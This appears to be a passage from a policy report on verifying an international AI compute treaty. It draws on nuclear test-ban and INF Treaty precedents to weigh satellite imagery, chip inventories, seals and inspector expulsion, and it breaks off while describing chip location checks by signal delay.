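In August 2019 a deadly explosion hit a naval missile range on Russia's White Sea coast. Several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity in the air stopped sending data soon afterwards. Later that month, Insurance Journal reported that two were working again and sending the missing data. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, praised Moscow's "excellent cooperation". Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that sharing the data was voluntary.

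Ryabkov had a point, because the treaty was not in force. Late data are still useful, especially if the station signed them when it recorded them. But for some days other governments had no readings from those stations, just when they most wanted them. What a verifying state may infer when a station stops sending data is a separate problem.

In November 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the treaty, arguing that Russia should have the same options as the United States, but the stations kept operating. A year later Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, said Russia had since started operating another one, bringing the number sending data to 32, according to Ghana News Agency's *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit*. In 2025 the CTBTO trained Russian station operators at Dubna, near Moscow, and was working to renew equipment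 at the Russian stations in Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino.

Russia was still taking part in November 2026. In a 16 November interview with Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Floyd said that Russian experts were "of course" among the roughly 250 people from more than 60 countries rehearsing an on-site inspection in Namibia. The day before, Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026) reported that Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov thought nuclear tests might resume somewhere in the world and said that Russia would respond if they did.

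Russia has reasons to stay in the network. It receives all the network's data, including recordings from American stations, and might lose them if it stopped sending its own. As a signatory, it is also not supposed to undermine the treaty's purpose. But cooperation has carried little risk for Russia since 2023, because it has conducted no known nuclear test for the stations to record. The 2019 outage came when there was something Russia might have wanted to hide. Its conduct therefore shows that data can keep flowing through a war and a withdrawal of ratification, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if Russia tested a nuclear weapon.

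The network also has funding problems. The United States had not paid its 2026 contribution by August, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP.

### The Lop Nor accusation

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 (Michigan Public, 2026). He said China had muffled the explosion by decoupling and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The United States had voiced suspicions about Chinese testing since 2019, but this was its first direct accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

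Floyd replied the same day that on 22 June 2020 the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the American evidence. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor at 09:18 Greenwich time, and that it came from the Lop Nor test site about 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He would not give a yield or say whether the United States had other intelligence. The station, PS23, belongs to the international network (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026), so the United States based its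 public case on data also available to other signatories, including China.

Magnitude 2.75 is tiny for a nuclear test. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for ten known tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996. Because the scale is logarithmic, even the smallest of those tests moved the ground about 140 times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event would.

In a second statement on 17 February, Floyd said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test from about 500 tonnes upward. These were far smaller, so the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. Both of Floyd's statements can be true, although Osugi finds it unclear why he first reported nothing suspicious and then, eleven days later, two events. Floyd first said that no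 event looked like a nuclear test, and later described what the network had recorded at one particular minute, after the United States had made that time public.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before accusing China.

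### One recording, several readings

NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological foundation, examined the signal independently. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, which is typical of an explosion. But small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when recorded at only one station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. "I would not say that there's really strong conclusive evidence," its head of verification, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel.

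A single station also locates a source poorly. Seismologists have only the direction of the waves and the delay between P waves and S waves, which gives the distance. For a source 720 kilometres away, a three-degree error in direction shifts the estimated location by almost 40 kilometres. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart. Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site, while SWP places the source directly beneath it.

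The estimated yield depends on whether China set off the explosion in a cavity, which would muffle it. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes for an ordinary explosion. According to the 2012 National Research Council review that Liang cites, a cavity in hard rock might weaken the signal 20 to 40 times. The same tremor could therefore come from a muffled explosion of 60 to 600 tonnes. Analysts also disagree about the rock. Liang says China's known tests at Lop Nor took place in granite and other rock, while *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, describes the area as a salt lake well suited to muffling explosions this way, known as decoupling. A cavity in salt could weaken the signal by as much as 70 times.

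Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, but a test could have left no visible trace or taken place elsewhere on the site. No one has announced detecting radioactive material.

Kitov searched the network's recordings again with a more sensitive method. The software matches each stretch of recording against the signals of 76 earlier events in the region, instead of looking for shaking that is stronger than usual. Because Kitov did not know the time of the alleged test, the search covered all of 21 to 23 June. It found 30 possible events, none yet reviewed by an analyst, including 12 on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industry. The alleged test also falls within those hours, though this is weak evidence for an innocent explanation.

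The official bulletin for those three days lists only one event in the area, a magnitude 3.87 tremor more than an hour after the alleged test. Kitov considers this tremor too strong to be mistaken for the test. In this part of Asia, the bulletin is complete only above about magnitude 4 and omits many smaller tremors, so the absence of the 09:18 event is not suspicious in itself.

SWP comes closest to the American position, but NORSAR's verdict is better supported. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive but thinks it points to a nuclear test, and suggests that the second signal was the cavity collapsing after the explosion. The CTBTO's coordinates place the two signals 60 kilometres apart, which would make this impossible if the coordinates were exact. They are too uncertain to rule out a collapse, but also too uncertain to show that both signals came from one place. SWP also treats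 the lack of a convincing Chinese explanation as a reason for suspicion. This is a weak argument, because any government would find it hard to prove years later that it had not set off a small explosion.

Kazakhstan hosted the station, the data reached Vienna, and governments and outside seismologists could study them. They disagreed about what had made the ground move, but nobody in the dispute has accused anyone of doctoring the recording. More data from the same station could not settle the disagreement.

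Under the treaty, a state can ask another to explain a suspicious event and then request an inspection of the area. States may also announce large chemical explosions in advance, so that nobody mistakes them for tests. But the inspection and consultation procedures are available only once the treaty enters into force, and the accuser and the accused are both among the states delaying that. Parties to an AI treaty could quarrel in the same way over a shared power reading or usage record. They would do well to agree in advance which readings entitle a state to an inspection, because they are unlikely to agree after an accusation.

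Better calibration would also help. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The results may make American estimates more accurate, but China has less reason to trust them than Soviet scientists had to trust the 1987 measurements, because the Soviet scientists had helped to fire the charges.

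## Observing AI data centres from outside the country

Training an AI model uses electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and requires a building, cooling equipment and thousands of chips. Another state can observe all of these to some degree without permission, using national technical means. But a data centre that only answers users' questions needs the same things, so none of them indicates training as clearly as a seismic wave indicates an underground nuclear test.

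### What satellites can see

The most detailed public work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit.

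The cooling units are the most useful thing to observe because they have to remove the heat from the chips. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

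Estimating a data centre's power from its cooling equipment fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Satellite images are most useful while a site is under construction. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, follows a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its developer announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. A verifying state could check a rival's declarations in the same way.

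Satellites are much worse at finding a site that nobody has mentioned. Epoch AI usually starts from a news story, a permit or a company announcement, and then searches the area. A government planning to break a treaty would try to suppress all three. Even though Epoch AI was studying mostly open societies, it estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

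Infrared satellites measure heat directly and could help show whether a finished site is running. The sharpest commercial one, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared promising because the heat is hard to mask, but note that a cheater could put the data centre underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

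Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculated that a 200 MW data centre on the seabed would warm the sea surface by less than 0.3°C if the current ran faster than 0.17 metres a second. That change would be too small to distinguish from natural variation. A listener could detect the hum of the site's transformers only from within about 5 to 20 kilometres, probably inside territorial waters, and ships and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

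They still think this is an unlikely way to cheat. Large training runs need frequent repairs. One Meta run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, which is few enough to track. A mine or an ordinary industrial building would be easier to use.

### From cooling towers to training compute

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for a site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe the method, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives further figures. The calculation has four steps:

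1. Cooling to power capacity. Analysts multiply the capacity of each cooling unit by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat that does not come from computers. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye left out another group of nearly identical buildings because they had far fewer cooling towers.
2. Power capacity to power in use. About 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied, which reduces the figure to 217 MW. One of the four buildings had not started operating. Without it, the total is about 170 MW.
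3. Power to chips. Dividing by about 1,500 watts per chip, which includes the chip's share of servers and networking, gives some 113,000 chips. Epoch AI inferred their types from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale.
4. Chips to computing capacity. Most of the chips are Ascend 910Cs, each about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. The site therefore has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second at full speed.

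That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Part of this uncertainty comes from the cooling model, which could in theory be wrong by a factor of two either way, although Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

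How quickly Horinger could break the example treaty's limit of 10^26 operations depends on how much of the chips' full speed a training run uses, which no satellite can measure. The table assumes 40%, as in the earlier example.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 36,000 | 81,000 | 141,000 |
| Useful operations per second | 2.8 × 10^19 | 6.4 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
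| Days to reach 10^26 operations | 41 | 18 | 10 |
| Most operations possible in a year | 9 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^27 |

These figures are for 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. With 16-bit numbers, chips typically run at half the speed, so the times double. Even so, the site could exceed the limit several times a year on the lowest estimate, so better images would add little to the evidence that it is capable of this. It is still unknown whether the site has exceeded the limit.

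Cottier and Bye found signs that three of the buildings were running. Some fans had coloured "ghosts" in the images, which means they were turning, and water vapour seemed to hang over at least one cooling tower. But the fans turn whether the chips are training a model or serving users, and a company could switch between the two overnight without changing anything outside. Epoch AI says the sites it tracks may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models, and it often does not know who is using them. Telling training from serving by power use would require sensors inside the building, and might not be possible even then.

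The estimate also relies on two inputs that satellites cannot provide: a published occupancy rate, and chip types taken from sales estimates. If Huawei had secretly filled the racks with smuggled Nvidia B200s, each as fast as 2.5 H100s, the same 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well outside Epoch AI's range. This assumes that each B200 drew 1,200 watts and that other equipment added 74% to the chips' power use.

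### Electricity, chip sales and intelligence

Electricity records would show how much power a site uses over time, which is more useful than knowing its cooling capacity. A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings falls after hours. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also run around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 MW.

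The verifying state would also have to get the records by espionage, because a hostile host would not let its utilities share them. A data centre attached to its own power station might not appear in the records at all. Satellite images can sometimes provide an estimate of a site's power supply instead. At SpaceX's first Colossus site, FAS judged that a new substation could supply about 150 MW because it was the same size as one whose capacity the local utility had published. This matched the utility's earlier announcement that the site would get another 150 MW.

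Chip production is easier to follow because few companies are involved. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI used memory supply to estimate how many chips Huawei can make, and found that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

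Such an estimate puts an upper limit on how much computing power a country can have, wherever the chips are. Customs and sales records can narrow the estimate, and a seller's records remain available after the buyer stops cooperating. But these records miss smuggled chips and chips the host makes itself. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They think many of the rest could be traced with more work, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, nine times as many as at Horinger. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or what it is used for.

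Public estimates of data-centre capacity can be poor even when nobody is trying to hide it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published figures for China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Intelligence agencies could in principle find out what the chips are doing by intercepting messages, breaking into computers or recruiting human sources. Baker and colleagues count this as a full layer of verification and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. They also warn that it is unclear how well this works and that third parties would find it hard to check. A government that publishes an intercepted message may lose the source. That may be why the United States would not say whether it had more than the seismic recording from Lop Nor.

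### Small and scattered sites

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their estimate rests largely on one test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Cooling probably explains the difference, because large sites need cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres, while small ones can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel. The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size of site and the time it would need for a forbidden run, again at 40% of full speed.

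| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Very large plant | 15 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 5 months | 1.5 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 4 years | 15 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | 40 years | 5 months |

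Satellites could find most single sites powerful enough to exceed a limit of 10^26 operations in a few months, provided that the host country did not disguise them. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a disguised site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They add that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

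Distributed training makes even large training runs harder to detect from above. In an ordinary large run, the chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections and is easiest within a single building. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary. Ten sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents could then do roughly the work of one site of 10,000, with some loss of efficiency, and none of them would stand out from above. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres.

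The compute needed for a dangerous model is also likely to fall as algorithms improve. A state that wants to match the leading projects will still need large sites for now, because those projects keep growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had risen 4.1-fold a year since 2010. But a treaty meant to prevent a particular capability has to lower its limit as that capability requires less compute. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues already sets its limit at 10^24 operations. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed that in about two weeks, with chillers that would look normal on a hospital.

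### The comparison with seismology

Training and serving AI models produce the same kind of heat, so heat doesn't distinguish them the way ground motion distinguishes an explosion from an earthquake. Nobody can hold back a seismic wave, but a data centre's operator can choose where its heat goes and divide it among fifty buildings.

Epoch AI's range for Horinger is about as wide as the factor of two that the US government allowed when estimating the yields of Soviet explosions. The main weakness of the Horinger estimate is that it describes what the site could do, whereas the yield estimates described explosions that had happened.

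Unlike an explosion, which is over in a moment, a data centre can be observed for years, so the verifying state loses very little if clouds block its view for a week. Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, and they will stand for many more years.

### Treaty clauses against interference

Arms-control treaties have protected observation from outside since 1972. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. Neither could lawfully blind the other's satellites or build a roof to hide a missile launcher from them. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar commitment for AI.

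The old wording would leave gaps in an AI treaty. It protected only observation consistent with international law, which covers satellites but hardly the theft of a power company's records. It also let each side keep its existing construction practices. Some ordinary data centres already have no visible fans, so a host could hide its cooling and call the design normal. An AI treaty would need to specify which equipment must stay in view and whether large sites may be underground. Teague and colleagues think surveying the seabed with underwater drones would need express permission too.

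A state can respect such a clause and still mislead observers about what a building is for. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States said it was an early-warning radar, which the 1972 treaty did not allow at that location. Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989. Analysts could cite the radar's design and the direction it faced as evidence of its purpose, but they would have no such evidence for data halls that look identical whatever their use.

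A non-interference clause protects satellites in a crisis only while the host wants to stay in the treaty. Either party could leave the 1972 treaty on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, also had a non-interference clause, which lapsed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Fear of retaliation may protect satellites for longer than the law does, because both sides rely on them for warning of a nuclear attack. That fear is probably less likely to stop a host from hiding a cooling tower, which is much less provocative than blinding a satellite.

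The clause is therefore most useful before a crisis. If the host has built in the open for years, the verifying state will still know at stage 4 where the large sites are and roughly how much power each can use, though it may not know whether the chips are still there.

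## On-site inspection and what is left when inspectors are expelled

The verifying state needs inspectors inside a data centre to count the chips there. Once the host expels them, their findings go out of date at a rate that depends on the number of chips and the condition the inspectors left them in.

### From inventory to random samples

Inspection begins with a declaration. In nuclear safeguards, a state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors then check the report (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI chips. Under its draft agreement, each state has 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s combined into declared sites and hand over a register. The register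 lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state updates it every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so a state can't take working chips off the register by reporting them as scrap.

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the probability that a sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1,000 chips out of 100,000 are missing, 300 checks will reveal it 95% of the time. If 5,000 are missing, 60 checks are enough for the same probability. The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves and read the serial numbers, or the host could show them the same chips twice.

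A serial number doesn't show whether someone has altered the chip, so inspectors also look for signs of tampering. They can find a broken casing or an extra circuit board, but probably not a change inside the chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rules out trusting any processor that the verifying state did not make itself, even after an inspection. MIRI wants an international halt to advanced AI development and also published the draft agreement.

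The inspectors also trace the cables, because 100,000 chips can share a large training run only if they can exchange data quickly enough. They compare the connections with the register and look for cables that lead somewhere unexpected. Baker and colleagues add a check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

Before leaving a room, the inspectors seal cabinets and point cameras at the chips. The seals and cameras preserve what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that items already checked have not been moved or altered. If the record has a gap, the inspectors have to count the items again. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

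Scher and colleagues also want inspectors permanently on site, because they expect chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. If the treaty's technical body decided it could not rule out forbidden work at a site, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

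The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host must open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, which draws on data from 33 arms-control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest letting unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically. They point out that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator.

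### Thirty inspectors at a missile factory

The closest precedent for permanent inspectors is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah. Both teams could patrol the perimeter and check vehicles at the gate, but they could not enter the plant.

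Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked alike, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. The Americans could weigh and measure railcars, and image the missiles through their canisters. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened.

The imaging machine, an X-ray scanner called CargoScan, caused a crisis in March 1990. Soviet officials had not accepted that it was ready, and refused to let the Americans scan a railcar. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans watched the car from 1 March until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials moved it out. Two more cars left unscanned that day. The Americans still measured all three by hand and had the canister in the first one opened. The US Secretary of State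 protested, experts from both sides spent five days at the plant, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month. Because the inspectors were still at the gate, they could use cruder methods during the few weeks they were without their best instrument.

According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the inspectors stayed through the break-up of the Soviet Union and left on 31 May 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ended. Reciprocity probably helped, because a government that expelled the other side's team could expect its own to be expelled. The treaty continued without inspectors for another 18 years, until the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations.

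Portal monitoring suited missiles because a missile has to leave the factory in one piece. At a data centre, guards at the gate could stop people smuggling chips in or out, but the operator can break a limit on training by running a different program. Inspectors would therefore need to work inside the building, which the INF Treaty never allowed. They would also have to cover many sites instead of one and would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

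### How long the last inventory stays true

Suppose inspectors finish counting 100,000 chips on Monday and the host expels them on Tuesday. From then on, the host can put the chips to other work within hours, or start loading them onto lorries. But a forbidden run still takes time. If N chips each do r useful operations a second, a run of C operations takes

t = C / (N × r)

The site has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, for a total of 4 × 10^19. At that rate, it reaches the example treaty's limit of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table gives the time for other numbers of chips and for the draft agreement's lower limit of 10^24.

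| Chips | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 30,000 | 3 months | 23 hours |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 300,000 | 10 days | 2 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 42 minutes |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, 29 days becomes about two weeks.

A host with 100,000 chips could expel the inspectors in the morning and exceed the draft's strict limit by evening. A limit this low leaves a wider margin before models become dangerous, but it also makes the last inventory almost worthless as evidence that the host is still complying, unless the chips are in a condition that delays their use.

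A host that keeps buying chips also shortens the interval. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries during which computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, 29 days would shrink to about 7 in a year. Gan models a longer interval, the time a country that secretly resumes development would need to catch up with the paused leader. In the main example, it falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. About 19 months into the pause, it would be so short that the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance would cost more than the agreement was worth to the two countries. The inputs are assumptions, but any agreement would probably face the same general problem while chips accumulate. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production, partly for this reason.

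### Leaving the chips harder to use

While inspectors are still present, they can insist on arrangements that would slow the host down after they leave, such as limits on the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe pods of 128 chips with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text answers to users but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange in an ordinary training run. One pod alone would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations, but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24.

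To use all 100,000 chips together, the host would have to rewire nearly 800 pods. The delay would be short if the old switches and cables were stored on site, and longer if they were abroad. Scher and colleagues mention moving key AI infrastructure to third countries as an extra safeguard. A government might more readily agree to send away only the network equipment, since it would keep its chips.

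Switching chips off under seal adds less time, because breaking a seal takes minutes and the host then only has to restart and test the machines. To illustrate, the table below adds assumed delays to the 29-day run.

| Condition of 100,000 chips when inspectors leave | What the host must do first | Assumed delay | Total time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, fully connected | Load another program | None | 29 days |
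| Off and sealed, still connected | Break seals, restart and test | 14 days | 43 days |
| Running in pods of 128, old equipment in storage | Rewire the site | 60 days | 89 days |
| Off and sealed, network equipment abroad | Obtain and install replacements, restart | 120 days | 149 days |

A shutdown has another advantage, not shown in the table. Satellites have a reasonable chance of telling a hot data centre from a cold one. If all the chips at a site are supposed to be off, spinning fans and warm cooling towers are evidence of a violation, and the verifying state could look for them from abroad throughout the 29-day run. The host might still move the chips to smaller, less conspicuous buildings.

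Pods also have a weakness, because newer methods of distributed training might let a host start a run without rewiring anything. Scher and Thiergart concede that their limits may stop working as training methods change. The limits would also hinder permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

### When inspectors come back

If the host readmits the inspectors after 180 days, they can count the chips again and check the serial numbers. A full match would show where the chips are now, but not what they did while the inspectors were away. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform 6.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for six forbidden runs.

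An intact seal on a switched-off cabinet is evidence that nobody removed or reconnected the chips inside, so inspectors can leave those chips out when they calculate how much computing the site could have done. About 16,000 unsealed chips could supply the 2.9 million chip-days of a forbidden run in 180 days. If inspectors return after 180 days and find fewer than 84,000 of the site's 100,000 chips under intact seals, they can't rule out a forbidden run there. After a year, they would need to find about 92,000 under intact seals.

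A seal on a cabinet that was running proves much less. It can show that the same chips are still inside, but not whether they were used to answer users' questions or to train a new model. A broken seal shows that someone probably opened the cabinet, but not when or why, and the host may say that there was a fire.

A camera can show when something happened and perhaps why, if it kept recording and nobody altered the footage. But it runs on the host's electricity, and an hour-long power cut leaves an hour unrecorded. Even complete, unaltered footage of servers shows only whether anyone touched them, not what they were running. A live video tour offered in place of a visit is weaker evidence still. IAPS warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that remote inspections are easier to stage than physical ones, for instance with AI-generated video.

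An intact seal becomes weaker evidence the longer inspectors are away. Cankaya notes that a government can secretly practise on copies of the monitoring equipment. During normal inspections, it would still have to defeat the real equipment without anyone noticing, but after expelling the inspectors it can work on the real seals for months. Cankaya therefore regards seals and cameras as one layer of protection and expects the system to also need physical monitoring, possibly by guards.

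If the host did train a forbidden model, finding out later doesn't undo it. The inspectors can reseal the chips, but the model is a file, and the host may have copied it to many places.

### The first method available and the first to go

The main argument for inspection is that it could start soon. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up chip counts and a register in less than a year, while secure chips that report their own location are at least two years away. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work still says that in-person inspections could begin almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) independently rates them "currently deployable", though too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. It adds that the most demanding audits, which include short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips, are not yet feasible. States could therefore start counting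 chips well before they could be sure that nobody had tampered with them.

The INF Treaty followed the same order. Inspectors reached Votkinsk a month after the treaty took effect, but the CargoScan scanner was not in regular use until almost two years later. If the two governments had waited for it, nobody would have watched the gate in the meantime.

Inspectors are also the easiest part of the system to remove. A host can expel them in a day, as nuclear inspectors have learned in North Korea, Iraq and Iran, and it can always say that they were spies. The draft agreement is particularly vulnerable to this. It requires chips to be switched off if monitoring fails, but it relies on inspectors, or on other methods its technical body has approved, to confirm that the chips are off. If the inspectors have gone and the other methods are not ready, the only remaining checks are satellites and intelligence.

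For this reason, a treaty should not rely on inspection alone, but it should not delay inspection either. Inspectors can establish how many chips exist, match power readings to known work, and remove network equipment, none of which a satellite can do. Their inventory will give intelligence agencies a useful starting point for years. A treaty should therefore put as many chips as possible into a condition that takes months to reverse, early on, while the host is still cooperating.

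*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving such an agreement, partly because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long. That reasoning applies to a rival that still has to build one, but a state leaving the treaty already has its data centres, and with 100,000 connected chips it could finish four forbidden runs before the notice expired. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing state would have to send its large groups of chips abroad or destroy them under supervision. That would solve the problem if the state complied, but a state that had already expelled the inspectors would be unlikely to do so.

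## Chips that report their location or need a renewed licence

If AI chips reported their own location, the verifying state could keep the inspectors' count of chips up to date without further visits. It could also insist on chips that stop working unless their licences are regularly renewed. Both arrangements have to be in place while relations are still good. If relations then break down, location reporting fails first, because cutting the data link ends the reports at once but doesn't stop licences from running out.

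### Measuring distance by delay

A chip could carry a satellite-navigation receiver, but those signals are weak indoors and fairly easy to imitate. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that instead times the chip's replies to servers around the world. It has three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
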